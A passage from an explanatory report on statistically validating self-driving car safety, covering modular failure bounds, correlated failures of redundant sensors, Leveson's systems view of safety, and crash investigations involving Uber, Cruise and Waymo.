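P(car fails) ≤ 2 × [P(g₁) + … + P(g_k)] + P(car fails, given that no sub-module fails).

The last probability is the residual term. The factor of 2 comes from the condition in their lemma that all the sub-modules work at least half the time. Their text instead gives the condition that the car fails at most half the time when all its sub-modules work, but the proof does not use it. Neither condition is necessary, because the sum of the sub-module failure probabilities and the residual term is an upper limit on the car's failure probability without the factor of 2.

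They expect the sum to be very small and assume the residual term is "close enough to zero". Their example of what this term contains is a tyre that suddenly explodes.

The conclusion is valid if its premises are true. One premise is that dangerous vehicles are no harder to detect than others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue for this on the grounds that dangerous vehicles are close, so they look large, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. An overturned lorry is a counterexample. Its roof or underside faces the camera, which few training images show, and it usually lies across the carriageway, so it is both unusual in appearance and dangerously placed. If one in 10,000 dangerously placed vehicles is like this and the detector misses half of them, these cases alone give a miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for dangerous vehicles. That is 50 times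 the overall miss rate if the detector misses one vehicle in a million.

The premise can also fail because of how the tester counts misses. An image of an empty road contains no vehicle to miss. If nine in ten images are empty, the miss rate across all images is a tenth of the rate across images that contain a vehicle, which include every dangerous case.

The test data must also resemble what the car will encounter on the road. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it assumes that most future data will resemble past data. Mobileye's 2017 paper proposes testing perception on recordings of human driving. It argues that any reasonable automated driver would see much the same scenes, and that engineers can alter the recordings to correct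 for the difference. This is plausible for ordinary traffic but less so just before a crash, when an automated car that has braked late may be closer to the obstacle than any human driver in the recordings was.

At ten per second, ten million images also cover only 278 hours of driving. The bound requires independent examples, but neighbouring images are nearly identical. Even if the images were independent, a limit of 2.6 × 10⁻¹² per image becomes about 10⁻⁷ per hour at 36,000 images per hour, which is about a third of the human death rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. One missed image rarely causes a crash, so the true figure should be lower, but the comparison with human drivers is much less favourable than it appears from the per-image limit.

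### The cost of bounding the residual term

The wet-road crash belongs to the residual term because perception and braking both met their contracts. If engineers add a wet-road requirement to the list, braking too late in the rain will count as the failure of a listed part. They can do the same for every cause they discover through hazard analysis or accident reports. Each addition shrinks the residual term, but the list provides no estimate of the causes nobody has thought of.

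Suppose the car has five sub-modules, each with a failure limit of 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Twice the sum of these limits is 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. If the residual term is 10⁻⁷, it makes up more than 99.9% of the total, so perfecting all five sub-modules would make the car almost no safer.

To measure the residual term directly, a tester has to run the whole car, set aside the cases in which a listed part failed, and count the failures among the rest. Parts this reliable leave almost no cases to set aside, so the procedure amounts to an ordinary whole-system test and needs as many examples. By the 3/n rule, the tester needs about 115 billion failure-free examples to show that the residual term is no larger than the contribution of the five sub-modules. This is the 1/ε requirement that dividing the system into parts was supposed to avoid.

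Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that no end-to-end system can achieve a failure limit far below 1/m from m examples. Without the assumption about the residual term, a modular system can't either. Their argument shows that a developer who has other good reasons to believe the term is tiny can do far less testing, and those reasons may be easier to find when each part has a defined job. But the product bound applies wherever a crash requires several separately testable failures, even if the stack isn't modular. For example, an end-to-end network and an independent emergency brake might both have to fail.

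### Failures that last

Multiplying two channels' failure probabilities per example counts only the cases where both fail on the same example. Developers usually state reliability as a mean time between failures, and multiplying those times is a different operation. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Intel, Weast (2020) sets a goal of 10⁷ hours between dangerous sensing failures. He considers it infeasible to demonstrate this by driving, which he says would take 30 billion miles, although 10 million hours at his speed of 30 miles per hour is 300 million miles. He proposes two independent channels with 10⁴ hours between failures each, and multiplies these figures to get 10⁸ hours.

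Multiplying the two channels' mean times between failures gives square hours, so the calculation also needs the duration of a failure. If each channel fails once in 10⁴ hours on average and stays failed for d hours, two independent channels are out of action together about once every 10⁸/(2d) hours. This agrees with Weast's answer if a failure lasts half an hour. If failures last a tenth of a second, the interval is about 18,000 times longer. If they last ten hours, as mud on a lens might, the interval is 5 million hours, and the system misses the goal even though the channels are fully independent.

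### A calculation for one braking function

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) work through a case that avoids some of these premises. Their car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear. It brakes fully as soon as its estimated distance to the nearest object falls below a threshold, which is somewhat longer than its stopping distance.

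With the numbers from the dry-road example, the threshold might be 60 metres and the stopping distance 43, which leaves the car 17 metres to notice the object. If it makes ten estimates per second, it gets eight chances, and it crashes only if all eight estimates are too long. If each estimate has a 0.1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the probability of eight errors in a row is 10⁻²⁴. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not assume independence when arguing that a system is safe, since whatever fooled the system in one frame is probably still there in the next. They take the worst case, in which one error means eight errors, so the probability of a crash is 0.1% per object. They assume independence only to show that a system is unsafe. If its errors would cause too many collisions even when independent, errors that tend to occur together would cause more.

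The expected number of collisions per kilometre is then at most the number of objects per kilometre multiplied by the probability of missing one. With fewer than one object per 100 km and a miss probability below 0.1%, the car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km on average. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about dangerously placed vehicles, because the miss probability is measured on objects already in the car's path. If the tester is 95% confident of each figure, they can be at least 90% confident of the result.

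For a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres, both limits are 0.001. If the true values are half that, 15,922 perception samples and 26,498 km of road observations give each test an 80% chance of success, at 90% confidence overall. A whole-car test at the same confidence would require 2.3 million km without a collision, about 87 times the distance needed for the road observations.

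With one object every 2,000 km, a car would have to drive about 32 million km to collect the 15,922 perception samples, much further than in the whole-car test. The saving therefore comes from staging the encounters, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest designed experiments for this purpose. The saving holds only if the staged objects resemble those on real roads. Tests with cardboard boxes and tyres, for example, provide little evidence about how well the car would detect an overturned lorry.

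They describe the example as greatly simplified. It assumes that friction is constant, that nothing else on the road moves, and that braking for no reason does no harm, although on a real road it can cause a rear-end collision. Under these assumptions, the car can crash only if perception fails, so the residual term is zero.

### Perception errors and driving-policy errors

Most of the failures measured so far have been in perception. Mobileye gives a reason for treating driving policy, its term for the car's decisions, differently from perception. Two people shown the same scene will agree on whether there is a car ahead, so a tester can count perception errors against a known truth. They may disagree on whether to yield at a junction, because the answer depends on what the other driver would have done. Fewer perception errors are also always better, while driving policy has to trade safety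 against traffic flow. A car that crawls past every row of parked vehicles in case a child runs out is safer, but it blocks the street.

Perception and driving policy also differ in how a developer can test them. Mobileye checks its detectors open loop, on recordings that its driver-assistance customers have supplied over billions of miles, but such recordings cannot show what would happen if the car followed a new plan. Mobileye therefore sets separate targets. It wants perception to run as long as possible between failures and driving policy never to fail, and it pursues the second target through formal rules for safe distances.

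Perception and driving policy are less separate than these targets suggest. Mobileye counts a perception error only if it inevitably leads to a crash, and Weast likewise excludes mistakes that cannot affect safety, such as missing an object 50 metres from the road. This is sensible, but whether a missed vehicle leads to a crash depends on the car's speed and the gap it keeps, both of which the driving policy sets. A planner that follows more closely can raise the perception failure rate without any change to the detector, so the developer has to remeasure, or at least recalculate, that rate when the planner changes.

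The target of zero policy failures covers only accidents that the automated car causes. The policy's rules assume limits on how badly others will behave, such as how hard the car in front can brake. If another driver exceeds such a limit and the cars collide, the crash counts as neither a perception error nor a policy error in Mobileye's scheme. People may still be hurt, and the crash belongs to the residual term in the 2016 inequality.

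## Whether redundant perception channels fail independently

Multiplying the miss rates of two sensing channels gives the correct joint miss rate only if their failures are statistically independent. Two events A and B are independent if knowing that A has happened doesn't change the probability of B, so that P(B given A) = P(B).

Building redundant perception channels differently does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Engineers can have separate teams write the software, give one channel a camera and the other a lidar, and train the networks on different data. Each measure removes some causes of shared failure, but a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van still gives both sensors little to detect.

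### The cost of a small correlation

Suppose each channel fails on a given example with probability p. Score a channel 1 when it fails and 0 when it works. The correlation ρ between the two scores is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and ρ is P(both fail) − p² divided by that variance, so

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

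If each channel's failure probability p is 10⁻⁶ and the failures are independent, both channels fail on one example in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.01, both fail on about one example in 100 million (10⁻⁸), which is ten thousand times as often.

If the failures of two channels have a correlation of 0.01, each channel misses about 1% of what the other misses. The pair can then be at most about 100 times as reliable as one channel alone, however reliable each channel is. The product bound with c = 1.1 is much stricter, allowing a correlation of only about 10⁻⁷ for channels with p = 10⁻⁶.

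### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye divides its perception system into a camera-only subsystem and a lidar and radar subsystem. It argues that this makes them more independent, and treats the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' miss probabilities. Each subsystem also uses several algorithms for critical functions. The camera subsystem, for example, detects vehicles both by recognising patterns in one image and by triangulating between several cameras. Mobileye expects this design to make perception more robust and to allow each subsystem to be validated offline against a much shorter target time between failures.

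*Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?* (Yoshida, 2018) reports on a demonstration in Jerusalem in which a Mobileye car drove using only 12 cameras. This is evidence that the camera channel can support driving by itself, but not that the lidar and radar would work when the camera channel fails.

The physical argument for independent failure is stronger for sensors of different types. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. But the backup is often partial. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) uses the term "incomplete multisensor redundancy" for sensors that each preserve a different part of the required information. A lidar cannot read the colour of a traffic light, so the camera has no second channel for that task.

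Two sensors are also not separate channels if a single network depends on both. According to *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), some detectors that combine camera and lidar data lose much of their accuracy when the lidar degrades, because they use the images only as a supplement.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before anyone applied it to driving. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

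Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment occurred in more than one program, and all the shared faults they had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. The task was small and the programmers were students, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program. Butler and Finelli (1991), in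 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, report that later experiments confirmed the result.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained how programs written separately can fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

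P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average of θ. The failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard. The variance here plays the same role as ρp(1 − p) in the earlier formula.

Suppose one image in 10,000 has the sun low behind the road, and two camera networks each miss 1% of the vehicles in such images and none in any others. Each network then fails on one image in a million. Even if the networks' misses in low sun are independent of each other, both fail on 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ of all images. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures across all images would give the same joint failure rate, although neither network influences the other.

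Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how often a group of programs would fail if it decided by majority vote. They assumed an uneven distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible, with an average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a single program. Using five programs reduced that probability about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. Getting the probability below 10⁻⁹ took 17 programs, while five would have been enough with independent failures.

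Their model assumes that the same inputs are hard for every program. A camera and a lidar can find different inputs hard. The probability that both miss an object is then the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between how hard an object is for one and how hard it is for the other. The covariance is zero if what is hard for the camera is unrelated to what is hard for the lidar, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. This is the best argument for using different sensors, but it weakens to the extent that distance, obstructions or bad weather make objects hard for both.

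### Correlated errors in neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimated how much testing could be avoided if redundant perception channels failed independently. German roads had one death per 250 million km in 2019. They required an automated car to be ten times safer and allotted half of the remaining risk to perception, which allows one death caused by perception per 5 billion km. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate takes 15 billion km of driving without such a death. With one labelled frame every 10 metres, that comes to 1.5 trillion frames.

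This is their lowest estimate, and several of its assumptions are admittedly ad hoc. Their least favourable assumptions give 23,000 trillion frames. Labelling even the smaller number of frames would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

If the car has two independent channels and is in danger only when both fail in the same kilometre, each channel can be allowed to fail once in about 70,000 km. Testing both then takes 52.2 million frames in total. If their failures have a correlation of 0.01, each channel has to average 50 million km between failures, and the total rises to 36.9 billion frames. The reduction in test frames falls from a factor of nearly 29,000 to about 40.

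To measure how strongly errors correlate in practice, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 on the letters and 0.74 on the photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the networks' structure or starting weights made almost no difference, so even the most diverse pairs had correlations near 0.60.

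When the images were sorted by how uncertain the networks were, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain eighth but was 0.99 or higher in the most certain eighth. Wrongly labelled images would have this effect, since both networks would be marked wrong for the same correct answer. If the labels were right, the result is worrying for a car that relies on its networks' confidence to detect errors.

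Loss functions that changed what training rewards helped only a little. One penalised each network for favouring the other's wrong answers. On the letters, the strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but also reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. Another loss function made the correlation negative but improved combined accuracy even less.

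Showing each network a different view of the same object reduced the correlation between failures more. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated five sensors by giving each of five networks a different angle on the three-dimensional handwritten digits in the 3D-MNIST dataset. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any special loss function. At least one network was right on 97% of the digits, compared with 70% to 82% for each network alone. But Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that even the lowest correlations they observed would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

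The 97% counts a success whenever at least one network is right, but a car has no way to identify which one that is. If it brakes whenever any channel reports an obstacle, it also brakes for every channel's false alarms. Requiring a majority reduces false alarms but misses more real obstacles. When five networks classified the letters, a majority was right 92% of the time, barely better than a single network's 91%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been over 99%.

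These are small academic datasets, and the networks were wrong on roughly 8% to 34% of the images. The correlation could be quite different for detectors that fail once in a million images. It might well be higher, because engineers may find and fix the unusual failures first. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that the faults their programs shared may have been the ones most likely to survive testing.

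### Camera and lidar on recorded roads

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide more realistic evidence in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The first three columns of figures below come from their counts, and the last two are calculated from those.

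| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, which explains part of the overall correlation, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. But the correlation remains positive at every distance. If the correlation of 0.16 for the nearest objects also held for far more reliable detectors, a second channel would reduce the miss rate only about sixfold.

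That is a big assumption. These are research detectors, and the count includes objects that could never have affected the car's safety and treats badly placed detections as misses. Cao and colleagues found that the proportions changed with the detectors, although small objects such as pedestrians were always more likely than cars to be detected only by the camera. They did not test radar, and they could not separate the effects of weather and lighting with their data. The table is therefore good evidence against assuming independence, but poor evidence of how strongly failures are correlated in a commercial car.

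Detectors can also fail together because of something they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy. Testing each detector on clean recordings would not reveal either kind of fault.

### Testing for the correlation itself

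Each object the camera misses is a chance to test whether the lidar misses it too. To show with 95% confidence that the lidar misses fewer than 1% of these objects, a tester needs about 300 camera failures, and the lidar must detect the object in every one. If the camera fails on one image in a million, collecting those failures takes about 300 million images. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that both channels fail together on fewer than one image in 100 million also takes about 300 million images.

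The tester would need 3 million camera failures, which would take 3 trillion images to collect, to support the figure of 10⁻¹². Gottschalk and colleagues use a different calculation and also find that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Redundancy therefore reduces testing only if the developer has some other reason to believe that the correlation is low.

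Redundant channels can run for a long time without failing together even if their failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli consider two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs fail independently, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely record no joint failures. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night covers 100 years of driving in about five weeks, but it would need more than three years without a joint failure to rule out that rate.

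Comparing the channels' outputs makes it easy to find failures where only one channel detects an object, because the outputs differ. When both channels miss the object, their outputs match, so the tester needs another source of truth, such as human labels.

The tester can also seek out camera failures instead of waiting for them, for example by driving into low sun. This could produce 300 failures within days but, as with staged obstacles, the result applies only to similar cases. If the lidar detects every vehicle the camera misses in the glare, that is little evidence that it would detect a pedestrian half hidden behind a van.

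## Failures of the whole when every part meets its requirement

In the wet-road crash described earlier, perception and braking both met their contracts, but the car still hit the obstacle. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, has built a theory of safety around accidents of this kind. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is Mars Polar Lander, a probe that NASA lost even though every component worked as specified. Its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the probe had landed and shut down the engines during the descent.

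### Leveson's claim about emergence

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, one that belongs to a system and has no meaning for a part on its own. She writes, "Safety can be determined only in the context of the whole." An engineer can test on a bench how reliably a valve opens on command, but cannot say whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in. In a later paper, *Safety-III*, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall, where the gun is just as reliable but more dangerous.

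She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements under given conditions. By that definition, the brakes in the wet-road crash did not fail. A system with unreliable parts can also be safe if it is designed to fail into a safe state. For example, a detector that often fails to detect the road may do no harm if the car pulls over whenever that happens.

The claim can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, facts about each part alone cannot establish safety, because safety depends on how the parts interact and where the system operates. On the strong reading, even a full description of the parts, their connections and their surroundings could not establish it. Leveson's book gives some support to both. She writes that the shape of an apple is "eventually explainable in terms of the cells", although shape means nothing at the level of a cell, which fits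 the weak reading. A few lines later she describes emergent properties as "irreducible" at their own level, which sounds like the strong reading.

The weak reading defeats an argument that goes straight from a list of component scores to a claim about the car, but not a compositional argument, whose premises include the connections between parts and the conditions they rely on. The view that only observation of the whole car could ever justify a safety claim needs the strong reading, which is false for at least some systems. For example, Vaicenavicius and colleagues derived a limit on collisions for their simple braking function from the detector's miss rate, the braking threshold and the frequency of obstacles.

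A more defensible objection to composition is the practical one that, even if the facts about a car's parts and their connections determine whether it is safe, nobody may be able to collect them all or work out what they imply. Leveson describes many engineered systems as too complex for complete analysis and too organised for statistics, because their structure distorts the averages. This description may fit some cars better than others.

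Her view also gives little support for relying on crash counts instead. In *Safety-III* she warns that a long period without losses makes people overconfident even though the risk stays the same, and that success shows only that a practice is safe under the conditions encountered so far. She wants engineers to look for hazards in the design before anyone is hurt.

### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did as the car approached her at about 44 mph (20 m/s).

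| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Detected her by lidar and labelled her "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before braking |
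| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her as an object standing still or moving along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not cause hard braking.

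The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 28 metres. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected people at that distance.

Whether the unstable labels were a component failure depends on what Uber required of its classifier. Either way, nobody had required the predictor to keep an object's position history when its label changed, or to expect that people might cross the road at any point.

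The interaction between the parts also failed. The braking delay was tolerable only if the operator was watching the road, and she was looking at her phone. The Board gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software drove, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

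A requirement on a part or on a connection between parts could rule out each of these faults, as the weak reading would predict, but such requirements are much easier to write after a crash. But finding this failure didn't require millions of miles of driving. A track test in which a dummy pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk could have exposed it, provided that the test ran the whole system and let the software decide when to brake.

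### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The taxi braked but ran over her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

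Here the collision detector did break its requirement by reporting the wrong kind of impact, and the planner responded to that report as designed. A requirement was also missing, because the car did not have to confirm that nobody was underneath it before moving. Meeting either requirement would have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact.

*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a presentation that draws on Leveson's work, traces many accidents to a controller that acts on a wrong model of the thing it controls. The planner in the Cruise car acted on a wrong model of the collision, and the software of Mars Polar Lander acted as if the probe were on the ground. Leveson's book gives an example with a human controller, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, who left Zeebrugge with the bow doors open because he thought they were shut. The ship had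 no indicator light to show that they were open, and 193 people died.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to rule out a rate in that range. A review of what the car should do after hitting someone might have found the missing requirement much sooner.

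### A Waymo recall over chains and gates

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because it could let the cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation a year earlier into collisions with objects a competent driver would be expected to avoid. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone, and had updated its fleet before it filed the recall.

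The recall describes a failure of the vehicle but does not show whether the detector missed the chains or the planner misjudged them. Even with full access to the software, deciding whether a part failed would require knowing what requirements Waymo had written down. A missed chain would count as a failure of the detector only if Waymo had required the detector to find a thin chain at that distance. Leveson writes more generally that there can be no failure without specified or assumed requirements.

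Fleet driving was useful in this case because minor collisions drew attention to a class of object that the software handled badly. Waymo could fix the problem without knowing precisely how often it would have led to an injury.

### How driving changes what the parts see

According to Leveson, engineers who study a system's parts separately assume that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole and that no feedback loops connect the parts. That assumption fails for an automated car, which has a feedback loop that repeats several times a second. Steering moves the camera, which changes the next image, and that image determines how the car steers next.

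Suppose two steering networks run at ten frames per second, and each chooses a heading that is wrong by one degree in every frame. The first always errs to the left, while the second alternates between left and right. Their average absolute error on recorded data is the same. At 20 m/s, a one-degree error moves a car sideways at 0.35 metres per second, so without correction the first car is about a metre out of position after three seconds. The second stays within a few centimetres of its correct position.

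The inputs then change too. A network that learned from competent human driving has seen few images from a car that is a metre out of its lane, so it may make larger errors there, which carry it further from anything it has learned. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let ε be the probability of a mistake per step as long as the car stays in familiar situations, and let T be the number of steps. If the network recovers from each mistake immediately, the expected number of mistakes is εT. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car into unfamiliar situations where every later step is also a mistake. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps, and adding up the possibilities gives a limit of

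ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps (ten seconds of driving), the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if the car recovers immediately from each one, and at most about 5 if it does not. An open-loop test measures ε but does not show where in that range the car's expected number of mistakes lies.

Feedback can also make a car safer than its component scores suggest. A car that brakes for an uncertain object gains time and more images of it, and the detector may then classify it correctly. Uber's software lost that benefit because it neither slowed the car nor kept the object's earlier positions.

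Control engineers have long predicted how a feedback loop behaves from models of its parts, so a loop does not by itself rule out a compositional argument. But the loop means the argument needs a description of how each part behaves on the inputs it will receive from the other parts, including inputs absent from recordings of human drivers.

### Whether scores on recorded data predict driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) scored many networks that steer from camera images on recorded data, then let the same networks drive in a simulator. Two networks with the same average prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. The correlation between offline scores and driving performance improved considerably when the researchers chose the validation data and error measure with care, so the mismatch was partly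 due to how such networks are usually scored.

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested how well an object detector's scores predict driving performance. They put 16 detectors into a complete driving system and ran it in the CARLA simulator. Average precision, the most widely used detection score, predicted driving performance less well than the nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in an object's size, direction and speed. This is plausible because a planner needs a vehicle's direction and speed as well as its position.

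Some newer scores weight a detection error more heavily if it changes the planner's decision. This is close to Mobileye's proposal to measure sideways position in lane widths. Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on such scores alone. Like Mobileye's perception failure rate, these scores also need recalculating when the planner changes.

For planners, the mismatch can reverse a ranking. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners on the nuPlan benchmark in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. In closed loop, a planner built from simple rules scored above 90 out of 100, while a small network that forecast the human driver's path scored roughly 50. The open-loop score rewards staying close to what the recorded human did, which a planner does not have to do to drive safely. On that score, the network got above 80 and the rule-based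 planner below 50.

More recent work tries to keep the low cost of recorded data while testing how a system handles its own errors. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that, before the test begins, generates images from positions near the recorded route. The planner responds first to the real recording and then to the generated views, and the method gives most weight to the views nearest to where the planner's first plan would have taken the car. The scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results between planners (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

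These results show that scores on recorded data can help a developer choose between models, but the scores are much weaker evidence for a safety claim. The researchers compared them with driving in a simulator, which may itself differ from the road, and the driving scores combine collisions with factors such as progress and comfort. The models also ranged from poor to good, and a score that separates good models from bad ones may not correctly rank models that all drive well, because the differences between them are smaller. None of these studies establishes how often a car with an excellent component score will crash.

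### From system hazards to requirements on parts

Leveson treats safety as emergent, but the method she developed with John Thomas, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), still covers the parts. It starts from the harm to prevent and works down to them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives instructions for using it on real projects. Thomas's MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, presents it as a way to find flawed requirements and harmful interactions. Traditional methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failed parts, tend to overlook both.

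Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, models which parts control which others, identifies control actions that would be unsafe, and then looks for scenarios that could lead to them. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which are easy to illustrate with the Cruise car's command to pull over after a collision:

- The software does not give the command, and the car stays on a railway crossing.
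- It gives the command while somebody is under the car.
- It gives the command too early, before the sensors have had time to establish what the car hit.
- It keeps moving the car for too long, although something is resisting the wheels.

Each unsafe action becomes a constraint on the controller. The second, for example, becomes "the driving software shall not move the car after a collision while a person may be underneath". The engineers can divide that constraint among the parts. The collision detector has to report where the impact was, or that the location is unknown. The tracker must not discard a person who disappears from view next to the car, and the planner has to treat that person as possibly underneath. The last two requirements can be met with the car's existing sensors.

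In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her 2011 book, Leveson describes this division. Engineers first set constraints for the whole system, then refine them and allocate them to subsystems in enough detail for teams to build each subsystem independently. Her method therefore ends with requirements on components, which anyone citing her against all compositional arguments has to explain. She objects to starting with the components and assuming that reliable components make a safe system.

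In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), the safety researcher Simon Burton and two colleagues apply similar reasoning to machine learning. They derive the requirement on a learned function from the vehicle's safety goals, under stated assumptions about the vehicle's surroundings. The developer then has to show that the known causes of poor performance, such as situations missing from the training data, do not prevent the function from meeting that requirement.

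A 2024 seminar in which Burton took part reached a position between the two sides. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report the participants' view that a "safety metric for ML" is a contradiction, because safety is a property of the system. They nevertheless call for methods that break system safety metrics down into performance metrics for learned components and then recombine the component results. They also want metrics assigned to requirements rather than to components. A pedestrian detector would then have separate results for, say, a child stepping out at 30 metres and an adult waiting at a crossing, rather than a single accuracy figure.

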